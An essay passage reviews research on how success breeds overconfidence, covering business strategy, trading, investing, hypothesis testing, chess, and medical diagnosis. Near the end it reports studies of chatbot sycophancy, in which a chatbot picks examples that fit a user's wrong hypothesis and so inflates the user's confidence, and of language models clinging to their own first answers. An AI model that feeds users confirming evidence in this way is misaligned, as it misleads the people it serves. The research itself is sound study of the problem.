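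A near miss can make people complacent or cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people tend to take more risk afterwards if they see a disaster that did not happen, and to take precautions if they see one that almost happened. The pattern held in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of experience of such dangers.

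Complacency is harder to tell from good judgment outside the laboratory. Roberts and colleagues describe research finding that people whose homes escape a natural disaster by chance are less inclined to take precautions afterwards than neighbours whose homes were damaged. Some of the undamaged homes may have been on higher ground or better built, so their owners would have had less need for precautions. The neighbours also had to make repairs, which gave them a convenient opportunity to make their homes safer.

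### Staying with a strategy that worked

Success can make people persist with a strategy as well as take more risk. Earlier studies of hospitals, radio stations and semiconductor companies found that organisations change less when they are doing well. This is usually sensible, because a strategy that works is worth keeping and improving. It becomes a problem when conditions change and past success is no longer a good guide to the future.

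Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies before and after the US government stopped controlling prices and entry in their industries, which it did for airlines in 1978 and largely did for trucking in 1980. They compared the companies' profits in the five years before the change with their strategies in the five years after it. They measured persistence by how stable each company's figures were for items such as marketing expenses, average load and average length of haul.

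Companies that had been more profitable than their industry's median persisted more after deregulation. The standardised coefficient, which would be 0 if there were no relationship, was 0.83 for airlines and 0.24 for trucking companies. Companies that persisted more also had larger falls in profitability, although in trucking this link was weak and only borderline statistically significant.

The falls are hard to interpret because of regression to the mean. The companies that were most profitable before deregulation were likely to fall back afterwards whatever they did. In both industries, these companies lost the most ground and also persisted most. When Audia and colleagues analysed the falls, they took account of company size, range of business and changes of chief executive, but not earlier profitability, so some of the apparent harm from persistence may have been regression to the mean.

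The evidence that success caused the persistence has weaknesses too. A struggling company may have to cut its marketing or change its routes, while a profitable one can afford to keep its spending steady. Large organisations change slowly regardless of what their managers believe, although the analysis controlled for size. All 25 airlines had also kept their certificates for the whole ten years, so the data would leave out any company that went bankrupt, whether it had persisted or changed course.

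Audia and colleagues ran an experiment with 168 university students, each of whom ran a mobile phone company in a computer game. For the first eight of 13 rounds, the best strategy was to expand quickly and spend heavily on salespeople and advertising. Then the government in the game allowed competition between regions and growth slowed, so cutting prices and forming alliances worked better. All the students received warnings that deregulation was coming. They could also pay for the opinions of executives who had supported their character's ideas, or of those who had questioned them.

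The researchers gave randomly chosen students better advice at the start, which made them more successful than the others. After the change, the more successful students kept to the old strategy for longer and performed worse as a result. They were more satisfied with their results, and more confident in their own ability and that their strategy was correct. They also set higher goals and bought less information from the critics.

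This experiment avoids most of the problems with the company data because chance decided who received the better advice. But the more successful students had read detailed suggestions about which strategies would work, and then saw those suggestions confirmed. They may have persisted more because they trusted the advice than because they had succeeded. A cleaner test would give everyone the same advice and randomly make some companies grow faster.

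### Surgeons who learn from success

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino found that 71 heart surgeons adopting a new, less invasive type of operation learned more from their own successes than from their own failures. This suggests that success doesn't mainly make people complacent, because if it did, the surgeons should have learned more from their failures. The records covered more than 6,500 operations over ten years, beginning soon after hospitals introduced the technique. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died.

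Surgeons' improvement was more strongly linked to their own earlier successes than to their own earlier failures, but more strongly linked to their colleagues' failures than to their colleagues' successes. KC and colleagues explain both results by the way people assign blame. A surgeon who blames a patient's death on bad luck or the severity of the illness has no reason to change what she does, but she may blame a colleague's death rate on the colleague's mistakes and try to avoid making them.

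Other explanations are possible here too. A success may teach a surgeon more because it shows a whole sequence of steps that works, whereas a death often has several possible causes. Skilled surgeons also accumulate more successes, and hospitals may send them more patients or different ones. These differences could make success look more instructive than it is, and they are difficult to adjust for fully using hospital records.

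The study measured how well surgeons operated, not how confident they were. A surgeon whose true success rate rises from 95% to 97% has learned something, but she is still overconfident if she now believes it is 99.9%. The result therefore does not contradict the experiments in which success raised people's certainty too much, but it counts against the idea that success stops people from learning. Some studies have found that organisations learn more from success, and others that they learn more from failure.

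KC and colleagues also found that surgeons learned more from their own failures when they had more past successes. We would expect the opposite if a long run of success usually made surgeons less open to learning from a patient's death. A secure record may make it easier to admit a mistake, or experienced surgeons may be better at working out what went wrong.

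## Why is success read as proof of being right?

KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons learn little from their own patients' deaths because they blame bad luck. Economists and psychologists have offered several other explanations of how people can conclude too much from their successes. Some assume that people want to think well of themselves, while others would apply even to someone who had no such wish and used Bayes's rule correctly.

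### Taking too much credit

In 2001, the economists Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean published a model of a trader who learns how good he is from his own record. He follows Bayes's rule except that he gives his successes too much weight as evidence of ability, which is a mathematical version of self-attribution bias.

Suppose good traders forecast correctly 90% of the time and ordinary traders 50% of the time, and a new trader thinks he is equally likely to be either. After one correct forecast, he should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64% sure that he is good. If he gives success double weight, he will be 1.8/(1.8 + 0.5) = 78% sure. If his first forecast is wrong instead, he will be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17% sure with or without the bias, which affects only successes. After one right and one wrong forecast, he should be 26% sure, but the bias makes him 42% sure.

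Gervais and Odean predict that this kind of overconfidence rises early in a career and then falls. The same numbers show why. If half of all traders are good, unbiased traders will always be 50% sure of being good on average, since the good ones become surer as the ordinary ones become less sure. Traders who give success double weight would be above 50% for a long time:

| Forecasts made | Average belief in being a good trader |
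|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 200 | 53% |

Many ordinary traders are lucky in their first few forecasts and overestimate their ability. Later, they have failed so often that they recognize they are ordinary, even if they give their successes double weight. A larger bias can prevent this correction. If traders gave success triple weight, one right and one wrong forecast would together multiply the odds they assign to being good by 3 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 1.08. An ordinary trader, who is right half the time, would then grow more and more certain that he was good.

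The records of stock analysts and chief executives fit this model, but they have other explanations too. Laboratory experiments can test the bias more directly. In 2011, David Eil and Justin Rao told people how they ranked against others in intelligence and attractiveness. People responded to good news roughly as Bayes's rule requires but gave too little weight to bad news. Underweighting bad news has a similar effect to overweighting success. However, some later experiments found no difference in how people weighed good and bad news.

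### Blaming the wrong thing

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) examines what a person who is already overconfident will learn about everything else. In the paper's example, a man who overrates himself is disappointed by his team's results and decides that his teammates are less talented or lazier than he thought. He takes more control of the work, which makes the results worse, and he treats this as further evidence against his teammates.

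Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, turned this theory into a game. They gave 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, an intelligence test and ranked them by their scores. A week later, the men tried to guess hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10. They had four guesses at each number, and after a guess they saw their payoff, which depended on their rank as well as on the number and the guess:

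payoff = 20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × distance between guess and number).

The rank runs from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. The computer also added a small random error to the payoff it displayed. Participants did not know their rank, so a disappointing payoff could mean that the number was low or that they had done worse on the test than they thought. They had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each payoff.

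Suppose the hidden number is 0 and a man's rank is 0.475, but he is certain that it is 0.625. Ignoring the random error, this is what happens if he uses the tables correctly:

| His guess | Payoff he expects | Payoff he gets | Number that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 30.9 | −2.9 |
| −3 | 31.9 | 29.7 | −4.8 |
| −5 | 30.3 | 28.9 | −6.1 |
| −6 | 29.5 | 28.6 | −6.8 |

His first guess was correct, but accurate feedback led him away from it. Each wrong guess lowers his payoff, and he takes the lower payoff as a sign that the number is even lower. If he could guess fractions and had more turns, he would settle at −8.25, where he would expect a payoff of 27.7 and get it.

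His predictions would then succeed every time, even though he would be wrong about both his rank and the number. Heidhues and colleagues prove that someone in this position also passes a statistical test that compares his prediction errors with those he should expect. Comparing a belief with the data exposes some misspecified models, such as wrong beliefs about a fair coin, but not this one.

Their theory also predicts that people end up further from the truth when the penalty for mistakes is larger. With half the penalty for a distant guess, the same man would settle at about −5.6 instead of −8.25. Underconfidence does less damage. A man who thought his rank was 0.325 would get a better first payoff than he expected and raise his guess to 8, but he would come back down to about 3 after that guess paid poorly.

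In the experiment, 79 men overestimated their rank by an average of about 30 percentage points. On average, their second guesses were 3.7 below the hidden number, their third 4.2 below and their fourth 4.5 below. The change from the third guess to the fourth is small enough to be chance, but the drift from the second to the fourth is not. In other rounds, the payoff on the screen depended only on the first guess, so a bad second guess could not produce a new disappointment, and the guesses stayed about 3 below the number. This comparison makes it unlikely that the overconfident men drifted simply because they were worse at the task.

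The error was about 40% smaller than the theory predicted, partly because the men revised their beliefs about themselves more readily than the theory assumes. By the end, those who had overestimated their rank did so by about 17 points instead of 29. The instructions may also have encouraged the mistake, because they told participants to guess the number and did not ask them to work out their rank. Götte and Kozakiewicz chose this wording because people outside the laboratory rarely try to measure their own ability either. An investor, for example, is trying to learn about the market.

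Another experiment gave less support to the theory. People took tests that were marked incorrectly and judged how accurate the marker was. Overconfident people thought worse of the marker, as the theory predicts, but the experimenters found no evidence that this came from how those people learned.

### Counting only some of the results

Suppose an investor buys ten stocks, and five rise and five fall. She sells four that rose and one that fell. If she judges herself by her sales, she has four wins and one loss, but across all ten stocks she has five of each.

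Many investors sell winning investments more readily than losing ones, a tendency economists call the disposition effect. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that this tendency makes investors overconfident because they judge their skill by their realized gains and losses, meaning those on investments they have sold. Realized results are easy to remember and count, like a sports team's wins and losses.

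Researchers asked 1,479 customers of a Dutch bank to estimate how their 2019 returns ranked against those of the bank's other private investors, then compared the answers with the bank's records. Among investors with the same actual rank, self-estimates were 0.36 percentile points higher for each additional sale at a gain, net of sales at a loss. They were about 0.63 points higher for each additional net gain that investors remembered, and investors tended to remember their sales too favourably.

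These differences are small. An investor would need about ten extra net gains to rate herself four points higher. The customers were also barely overconfident as a group. On average, they placed themselves at the 56th percentile and belonged at the 55th. Gödker and colleagues also acknowledge that people who like to think well of themselves may both sell more winners and rate themselves higher.

To rule this out, they ran an experiment in which a computer decided what to sell. The 301 participants each chose five shares. Good shares had a 60% chance of rising in each period and ordinary ones a 40% chance. Participants saw three past price changes for each share before choosing. After each of the first four periods, the computer sold one of their shares, and they chose a replacement. For a randomly selected group it sold a winner whenever there was one, and for the others it sold a loser.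 Everyone could see the gains and losses on the shares they still held, which counted towards their pay along with the sales.

The two groups made almost the same profits and picked the same number of good shares, about 5.8 out of 18. But people whose winners had been sold thought they had picked 7.8, while the other group thought they had picked 6.9. People whose winners had been sold also put their chance of finishing in the top half of a future contest at 59%, compared with 47% in the other group. Total returns had no detectable effect on this estimate.

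Participants might have taken the computer's choice of what to sell as evidence about their skill, so Gödker and colleagues told 305 new participants exactly how the computer chose. The difference was at least as large, at 61% against 43%.

Another experiment with 602 people tested whether this confidence affected their decisions. After the forced sales, they could buy up to six shares or leave their money in a safe bond. Someone who picked well and cared only about average profit would have bought three, because only the three best-looking shares were worth buying. People whose winners had been sold bought 3.6 on average, and the others bought 3.1. The first group was 13 percentage points more likely to buy more than three. The gap was 9 points after adjusting for differences such as how much people had invested before the sales, since the groups may have differed by chance in their appetite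 for risk.

The experiments show that realized results affect confidence even when they contain no extra information about skill. They do not show how long the effect lasts or how much of real investors' overconfidence it explains. Investors outside the laboratory may also lose money by selling winning shares and keeping losing ones. Odean had earlier estimated that the shares private investors sold at a gain did 3.4% better over the next year than the losing shares they kept.

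### Tests that cannot fail

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many people guessed a rule such as "even numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8-10-12. Wason said yes each time, and they became convinced that their guess was right. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so 1-2-3 would have fitted too. Only 6 of the 29 participants named the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

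These people were using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis only on cases where it predicts a "yes". Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this is often a good way to find mistakes. Imagine 100 species of mushroom, with 10 red, 10 poisonous, and 5 in both groups. Someone who thinks that the red ones are the poisonous ones has a 50% chance of discovering her mistake if she tests a red mushroom, since half of them are harmless. If she tests one of the other 90, her chance is only about 6%, since just 5 of them are poisonous. Positive tests work well here because both red and poisonous mushrooms are rare.

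Now suppose that 30 species are poisonous, including all 10 red ones. Every test of a red mushroom will confirm her belief, and she will not learn about the other 20 unless she tests mushrooms that are not red. Wason's task has the same structure, because every set of numbers that goes up by two is also increasing. The positive test strategy fails when the hypothesis is a special case of the truth. People usually cannot know in advance whether they are in this situation, and they cannot find out from a long series of confirmations.

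Sometimes people cannot see the results that would show their mistake. In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth pointed out that an employer learns how well the people she hires perform, but not how well the people she rejects would have performed. Suppose two employers each interview 100 people and hire 20:

| Employer | Hired people who do well | Rejected people who would have done well |
|---|---|---|
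| Many good applicants, useless interview | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Few good applicants, useful interview | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 80 (13%) |

The first employer would have done equally well by choosing at random, but she sees an 80% success rate and has good reason to feel proud of her judgment. Half of the second employer's hires disappoint her, even though they are four times as likely to be good workers as the people she rejects. If the first employer also trains her new staff, and the training rescues half of those who would have failed, her success rate rises to 90% even though her interview is still useless. To discover that it is useless, she would have to hire some people she wanted to reject, which few employers are willing to do.

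### Examples chosen to fit the belief

A chatbot can create a similar problem by supplying only evidence that fits what its user already thinks. Chatbots built on language models often agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes how such selective evidence would affect someone who reasons perfectly but does not know how the chatbot chooses its examples.

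Suppose a user who has seen 2-4-6 considers two rules: "even numbers that go up by two", which she thinks is 60% likely, and "any even numbers", which she thinks is 40% likely. Every example of the first rule goes up by two, and suppose one in ten random examples of the second does too. She tells a chatbot that she favours the first rule, and it gives her 8-10-12. If she takes this for a random example of the true rule, she should now be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 94% sure of the first rule. But the chatbot would have given her an example that goes up by two whichever rule was true, so she should still be only 60% sure.

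Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about a whole population of such users. Write p(h) for a user's belief in rule h before the example, and p(d | h) for the chance of example d under that rule. They assume that each user names a rule at random in proportion to her beliefs, so that 60% of the users in this case would name the first rule and 40% the second. The chatbot then draws an example from the named rule. The average belief in h after the example is

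Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_k p(d | k) p(k)] × Σ_k p(d | k) p(k) = p(h).

The part in square brackets is Bayes's rule. The part after it is the chance that a user sees example d, which equals the denominator of Bayes's rule, so the two cancel. The remaining terms add up to p(h) because the chances of all the possible examples under rule h add up to 1, and the truth does not appear in the calculation.

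In the example, users who name the first rule become 94% sure of it. Of those who name the second, one in ten sees numbers that go up by two and also becomes 94% sure of the first rule. The rest see something else and rule out the first rule. The average belief in the first rule is therefore 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 0.1 × 94%, still 60%. The users have become much more certain, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. It seems more realistic that all of them would name the rule they thought more likely, in which case they would all become 94% sure of the first rule whether it was true or not.

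If the true rule is "any even numbers" and the chatbot draws random examples of it, each example has a 90% chance of ruling out the first rule. After three examples, only one user in a thousand would still believe the first rule was possible.

Batista and Griffiths tested these ideas on 557 people with a version of Wason's task in which the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, stated what they thought the rule was and rated how likely they were to be right from 0 to 100. Everyone began with 2-4-6. The later sets came from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, which had different instructions for different groups:

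| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Examples that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Examples that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, yet they ended slightly more confident than they began. Most people who saw random examples did not find the rule either, but they knew something was wrong, and their large loss of confidence was mostly justified.

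Batista and Griffiths did not plan the comparison between the default chatbot and random examples in advance. In the random group, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting examples. Too few people dropped out to explain a fivefold difference in how often people found the rule, but the drop in confidence could be somewhat misleading if those who left differed from the rest. Batista and Griffiths had predicted a difference between fitting and rule-breaking examples, but the share of people who found the rule, 8.4% with fitting examples and 14.1% with rule-breaking ones, differed too little to distinguish from chance. There is stronger evidence that the choice of examples affects people's confidence than that deliberately breaking their rule helps them find the right one.

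The default chatbot may have given supporting examples for a reason other than flattery. Batista and Griffiths note that a model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. For a fifth group, they told the chatbot to make people feel intelligent and correct, but not how to choose examples. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that praise made the task harder than the default did.

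### Does the wish to feel good matter?

If people misread results to protect their pride, they should do so less when judging someone else's ability. Götte and Kozakiewicz tested this by repeating their guessing game with 155 other men, whose payoffs depended on another participant's rank instead of their own. Men who overrated this person also drifted away from the hidden number, but less than men who overrated themselves. Their final guesses were 1.1 closer to it, or about 1.6 closer after adjusting for differences between the groups.

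The men also changed their minds about themselves more readily when the news was good. Among those who had underestimated their own rank, 30% had an accurate view of it by the end, compared with 18% of those who had overestimated it. When men judged someone else's rank, the figures were 18% for those who had underestimated it and 27% for those who had overestimated it. The two versions of the game took place a year apart, so the men were not randomly assigned to them, but the groups had similar test results and were similarly overconfident at the start. Pride seems to make the error worse, but it is not the only cause.

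Even taking credit for success and making excuses for failure need not come from pride. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, show that someone who starts out overconfident and then uses Bayes's rule correctly can appear to do both. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she is able and the exam is fair, a 50% chance if only one of these is true, and a 10% chance if neither is. She thinks the exam is equally likely to be fair or unfair. Here is what two such students would conclude, one of whom begins 95% sure that she is able and the other 50% sure:

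| Result | Conclusion | Student who began 95% sure | Student who began 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | The exam was unfair | 81% | 70% |
| Fail | I am able | 89% | 30% |
| Pass | The exam was fair | 65% | 70% |
| Pass | I am able | 98% | 70% |

A confident student is more likely than a less confident one to blame the exam when she fails, and less likely to credit an easy exam when she passes. Both students follow the same rule and differ only in what they believed beforehand, though an observer might think the confident student was protecting her self-esteem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know not only what people blame but also how confident they were at the start and whether they had good reason to be.

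Hestermann and Le Yaouanq also find that this kind of overconfidence can correct itself if circumstances change. A student who fails under ten different examiners cannot plausibly blame them all. In their model, overconfident people tend to become dissatisfied and move on, which exposes them to this sort of evidence, whereas underconfident people may stay where they are. Heidhues and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about overconfidence because the person in their model stays in one situation and never doubts his ability.

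Pride is also a poor explanation for the results of the three investment experiments. When Gödker and colleagues combined them, people whose losing investments had been sold gave themselves only a 45% chance of finishing in the top half, so they were underconfident. Someone who wanted to feel good could have taken comfort from the gains still in her portfolio. A perfect reasoner would not have made this mistake either, because all the information was on the screen. People seem to have used a convenient count that left some of it out.

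The hiring and chatbot examples would mislead even a perfect reasoner who did not know how her evidence was selected. If she knew that the chatbot chose its numbers to match her guess, she would ignore them and remain 60% sure.

A wish to feel good may still influence which evidence people see. Some explanations of why investors sell their winning investments involve emotion, and these sales produce a flattering record. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. People who choose a chatbot because it pleases them may become too certain even if they weigh what it tells them fairly.

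## Why does the search for alternatives stop once an answer works?

People who read too much into a success can still correct themselves if they go on collecting evidence and weighing it fairly. Premature closure makes this less likely because people look for less new information and give less weight to what they find. Even a positive test strategy involves testing the hypothesis, but people who consider the question settled stop testing it.

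### A formula that keeps working

In 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out exact amounts of water with three imaginary jars. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) give an example in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill jar B, then use it to fill jar A once and jar C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100. The formula B − A − 2C solved several problems in a row. Then Luchins gave people problems that a shorter formula, A − C, could also solve, and one that only the shorter formula could solve:

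| A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that most people kept using the long formula for problems like the one in the middle row. Many said that the last kind of problem had no solution, although people who had not practised the long formula solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude. It occurs when a familiar situation immediately brings an idea to mind and that idea keeps people from considering others.

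Luchins claimed that one practice problem had as much effect as many. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems that only the long formula could solve.

| Practice problems | Used the short formula on both problems where either worked | Solved the problem where only the short formula worked |
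|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

One success was enough to stop most students from using the short formula. But it took 20 or more successes before many of them failed a problem that required it, and 83% of all students solved that problem. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only 9 to 21 people each, and the decline in the last column was barely statistically significant. Students who had just solved 40 problems may also have been tired or bored.

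The middle column does not necessarily show a mistake, because Crooks and McNeil had told the students to work quickly and the long formula gave correct answers. It also became faster with practice. Students who had one practice problem took 32 seconds on it, while those who had 40 took 18 seconds on the last one. After the problem on which the long formula failed, students in every group used the short formula more often on two further problems, so a failure could restart the search.

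Familiar objects can have a similar effect. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes Karl Duncker's candle problem, in which people need to use a box as a shelf for a candle. Seeing the box used as a container makes it harder for them to think of it as a shelf. Psychologists call this functional fixedness.

### Where chess players look

Bilalić and colleagues studied whether experts also get stuck on familiar solutions. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to win and asked them to find the shortest win. One was a well-known five-move sequence ending in a smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players soon found the five-move win and said they were looking for a shorter one.

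Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups. The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar solution, the smothered mate, no longer worked. Every player who had missed the three-move win then found it. Much weaker players did about as well on this second position as the experts had done on the first. The familiar solution had reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations below them, who would almost never beat them in a game.

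To find out why, Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of other Candidate Masters. Those who saw the position with two solutions kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for another solution. They spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter win, and none of them found it. The researchers concluded that the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, which makes the idea look better and alternatives harder to notice.

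Eye movements alone cannot prove this, because a player may look at the familiar squares to check a solution she has already chosen. But the effect also appeared in solving times. Experts who had just seen the position with two solutions took 78 seconds to find the three-move win once the smothered mate was no longer possible. Similar players who had never seen the first position took 37 seconds, even though they had had less time to study the arrangement of the pieces.

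Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the effect depends on how good the familiar move is. They tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the part of the board relevant to that move, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts and only a minority of the novices chose it. Only one problem had a good familiar move, so the comparison may partly reflect that position. Still, it suggests that experts can abandon a familiar idea when they see that it fails, but find it harder to get past one that works well enough.

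### Options that nobody tries again

In the jar and chess problems, people had everything they needed to find the better solution. In daily life, people often have to try an alternative to learn how good it is, so those who avoid it may never discover their mistake. Psychologists call this a learning trap. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described one version, which they called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

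Suppose a café serves a good lunch on 70% of days. Each customer keeps coming back until her bad lunches there outnumber her good ones, and then she goes elsewhere for ever. Let x be the chance that this eventually happens. A bad first lunch, which has a 30% chance, drives her away at once. After a good first lunch, her bad lunches have to catch up and then get ahead, which has a chance of x × x. So

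x = 0.3 + 0.7x²,

and the solution that applies here is x = 3/7, or 43%. Almost half of the customers will abandon a café that is usually good, and they will never learn that they were unlucky. If the café served a good lunch on only 30% of days, every customer would eventually leave. People who think too well of an option keep trying it and find out, but people who think too badly of it do not.

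Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis showed in 2018 that general rules can trap people in the same way. Participants chose whether to approach or avoid each item, and learned what it was worth only if they approached it. Many settled on a rule that used one feature, although the true rule combined two. Their rule made them avoid some good items, but it worked for the items they approached, so they had no reason to question it. Fewer people made this mistake when they also saw what the avoided items were worth.

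### When stopping makes sense

Nobody can keep looking for a better answer to every question. Suppose a student has a formula that works, and looking for a shorter one would take her a minute. If she has a 10% chance of finding one, and it would save 10 seconds on each problem, the search saves an average of one second per problem. It is worth a minute only if she has more than 60 problems left. In general, searching pays if

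chance of finding something better × gain per use × number of uses > cost of searching.

By this rule, Luchins's participants had little reason to look for a shorter formula while the long one still worked. Once it failed, they had no solution, so they had much more to gain from finding another. Bilalić and colleagues also regard the Einstellung effect as a drawback of a normally efficient habit, since people who ignored their experience would have to treat every situation as new.

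The rule depends on an estimate of the chance that something better exists, and success can make this estimate too low. If the student wrongly puts the chance at 1%, she will search only if she has more than 600 problems left. Otherwise she will stop, which is reasonable given her estimate, but then she won't learn whether a shorter formula exists and her estimate will stay too low.

### Confidence and contrary evidence

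Even young children and other animals look for less information when they are sure. In experiments described in Baer and Kidd's *Learning with certainty in childhood*, three-year-olds, chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys checked inside a tube less often if they had watched an experimenter hide something in it than if something had blocked their view. This is sensible when confidence reflects knowledge. But Baer and Kidd point out that a series of lucky guesses could make a learner so confident that she stops collecting the evidence she needs to correct herself.

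They also report that adults and children rarely change beliefs they hold with high confidence, even when the conflicting evidence comes from a confident source. This can be reasonable. Suppose two people see evidence that is four times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. By Bayes's rule, someone who was 95% sure should now be 83% sure and keep her opinion, while someone who was 60% sure should now be 27% sure and change his. The more confident person makes a mistake only if her confidence falls by less than it should.

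In 2020, Max Rollwage and colleagues studied how confidence affects the way people process new evidence. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw more dots before making a final decision. Recordings of brain activity suggested that after confident judgments, people processed new evidence that supported their judgment but hardly processed evidence against it. Under Bayes's rule, high starting confidence already makes a belief harder to overturn, so ignoring contrary evidence as well counts that confidence twice.

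Such a bias could still help someone whose confidence is well calibrated. Baer and Kidd describe work suggesting that it makes her less likely to accept other people's confident but false claims. The same bias harms an overconfident person because it also makes her less likely to give up her own false beliefs.

### Doctors who stop too early

A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis may see no need for another test. In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but only 6% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests.

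The small drop in confidence resembles the hard-easy effect in quizzes, where confidence also changes less than accuracy. The researchers chose cases they knew were difficult, so the 6% is a poor guide to how often doctors are wrong in practice. A confidence of 6.4 on this scale also does not mean a 64% chance of being right. But the physicians' confidence was little help in identifying which cases needed more investigation.

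Graber and colleagues found that premature closure was the most common cause of the diagnostic errors they examined, but usually not the only one. Each case had almost six contributing factors on average, including poor communication and inefficient procedures. A doctor may stop at the wrong diagnosis partly because a test result never reached her.

Hindsight bias also makes these errors hard to judge. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a brain tumour will see clues to it in the notes, and may call the doctor's decision to stop looking premature even if it was reasonable at the time. In 2017, Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked physicians to look for cognitive biases in written case histories. The physicians found about twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong,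 and often disagreed about which were present. Studies that start from known errors, such as Graber and colleagues', may therefore overstate how often premature closure causes them. Meyer and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because it did not rely on reviewers looking back at the doctors' reasoning.

### Language models and their first answers

To test whether a language model sticks to its first answer, researchers can hide that answer from it, which they cannot do with a person who remembers what she said. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others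 the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes give a different answer when asked again. But its confidence in its first answer also rose by about 21 percentage points when it could see that answer, which gave it no new information about the city.

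In an easier task, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, so it was not simply copying. The answer's supposed source also mattered. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether the answer was visible or hidden.

Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should fall to

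(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average about 2.6 times as much as it should have. A drop that large would take the model in this example from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the right effect. A model can therefore give too much weight both to its own answer and to advice against it. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice opposed it, these errors partly cancelled out, leaving it only slightly overconfident. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential, but they did not test this. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. These models are all old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

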